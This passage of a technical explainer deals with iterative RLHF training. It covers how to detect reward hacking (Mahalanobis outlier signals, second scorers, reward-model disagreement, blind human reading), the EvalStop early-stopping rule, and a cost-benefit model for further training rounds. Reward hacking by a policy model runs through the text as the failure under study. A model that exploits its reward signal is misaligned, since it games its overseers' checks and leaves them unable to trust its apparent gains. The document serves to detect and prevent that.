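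They measure the separation with the *Mahalanobis distance*, which compares each deviation with the usual spread. If two independent numbers have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, a change of 0.5 is half a standard deviation for the first but five for the second. The code flags a response if fewer than 1% of SFT responses would be expected to lie that far out. Miao and colleagues propose using the share of flagged responses, which should start near 1%, as a warning signal for stopping training early.

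The signal requires this special reward model because the outliers did not appear in a standard one. GPT-4 identified the hacked responses by looking for common patterns, so the tests are weaker evidence that the signal catches unfamiliar exploits. The compression is also unlikely to remove a bias that annotators share, because that bias helps predict their choices.

The differences that *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* found in the policy's internal states could provide a similar signal. Neither paper tested its signal over several rounds with a retrained scorer.

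### What to check in each round

A practical routine combines several checks, since each can miss a failure that another detects.

| Check | When | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| A second scorer, on prompts kept out of training | Several times a round | Its score falls while the training score rises |
| Problems with checkable answers | Several times a round | Accuracy falls by more than two standard errors |
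| Length and KL divergence | Several times a round | Either keeps growing while the second scorer finds no gain |
| Entropy and prompts without a pair | Every round | Entropy falls and more prompts give no pair |
| Disagreement among reward models | Every round | It increases on the policy's new responses |
| Blind reading by people | Every round | Readers see no improvement, or notice a repeated habit |

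The developer should measure KL divergence from the SFT checkpoint rather than the previous round's policy, and track confidence and flattery along with length, as Lamparth and colleagues advise. The ensemble results of Coste and colleagues support watching for disagreement among reward models, though this won't reveal errors the models share.

Average scores can hide errors among the highest-scoring responses, so Wolf and colleagues compared whole distributions. A simpler check is whether the second scorer also gives high ratings to the 10% of responses with the highest training scores.

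Developers still need human readers because automatic checks cover only what someone has thought to measure. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends held-out human judgements, along with adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks. The readers should see responses from the old and new policies in random order, without knowing which is which.

A small sample is enough to reveal a new pattern in the responses, but not to measure a small gain in win rate. If 5% of responses share an odd phrase, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But a win rate based on 200 comparisons has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so it cannot reliably detect a gain of two or three points.

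### Stopping after two declines

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested a stopping rule for computing platforms that run many training jobs. The rule stops a job when its evaluation score falls twice in a row, and keeps the best checkpoint. In the paper's simulation, 60% of RLHF runs peaked and then declined, while the others kept improving. The rule caught 99.3% of the failing runs, and 98.3% of the jobs it stopped were failing.

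The reported false-alarm rate of 1.5% of healthy RLHF runs appears too low. A comparison rule that stopped every RLHF run had a false-alarm rate of only 64.5%, not the expected 100%. The calculation therefore seems to include other kinds of job, which that rule never stopped. Correcting for this raises the rate to about 2.3%. The table applies the same correction at different levels of noise in the evaluation score, which runs from 0 to 1.

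| Standard deviation of the noise | Failing runs caught | Healthy RLHF runs stopped, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 89% | 11% |
| 0.12 | 70% | 22% |

The training curves were synthetic, and Zhang and colleagues say the main evidence still missing is tests on real training records. The simulation also had no healthy runs that levelled off early. If true quality is flat and the noise is independent, any three successive scores have a one-in-six chance of falling twice in a row. False alarms could therefore be common once gains flatten, although stopping on a plateau sacrifices little. In the simulation by Wolf and colleagues, gains flattened after three rounds.

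The rule saved 24% of the planned computation with evaluations after every 5% of training, compared with 10% at intervals of 15% and less than 1% at intervals of 30%. Evaluating a four-round loop only between rounds would likewise delay detection of a peak after round two until round four had finished.

Choosing the highest-scoring of many checkpoints can exaggerate the improvement. If eight checkpoints are equally good and their scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of two points, the highest score will be about 2.8 points too high on average. The developer should score the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts before deciding whether to run another round.

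### Weighing another round against its cost

A run that has not failed may still have too little left to gain. A developer can estimate the value of another round as

expected benefit = v × (p × g − q × h)

where v is the value of one percentage point of true improvement, p is the chance that the round helps, and g is the gain if it does. The chance that the round makes the policy worse but still passes the checks is q, and h is the resulting loss. A bad round that the checks catch costs only the money spent on it, because the developer can return to the saved checkpoint.

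Suppose a point is worth $1,000 and an undetected failure loses three points. The first round gained eight points, and each later round is expected to gain half as much as the one before. Each round costs $40 for computation, as in the earlier example, plus $400 for 200 blind human comparisons at $2 each. The last row adds 20,000 new human labels at $1 each. The chances and gains are assumptions.

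| Decision | g | p | q | Expected benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run round 2 | 4 | 0.85 | 0.05 | $3,250 | $440 |
| Run round 3 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.08 | $1,260 | $440 |
| Run round 4 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.10 | $300 | $440 |
| Run round 4 with new human labels | 3 | 0.80 | 0.03 | $2,310 | $20,440 |

The developer should run rounds two and three, then stop. A fourth round with the existing scorer would be justified only if a point were worth at least $1,470. With new human labels, the threshold would be about $8,850, so a company with a widely used product might reasonably continue when a small research team would not.

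The answer depends heavily on q, which none of these experiments measured. If q were 0.2 instead of 0.1, an ordinary fourth round would have an expected benefit of zero and would not be worth running even if it were free. In that case, better checks would be more valuable than cheaper computation.

The one-point gain expected from round four is also hard to verify, because at a win rate of 64%, 1,000 test prompts give a standard error of 1.5 points. Reducing the error to half a point would take about 9,000 prompts, which would cost roughly $36 at the earlier price for GPT-4o labels. Adding prompts would not reduce the judge's bias.

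The stopping rule should be stricter when each round continues from the previous round's policy. Wolf and colleagues stress early stopping for such loops because overoptimised policies are hard to recover. If a check fails, the developer should return to the last checkpoint that passed and correct the scorer before training again.
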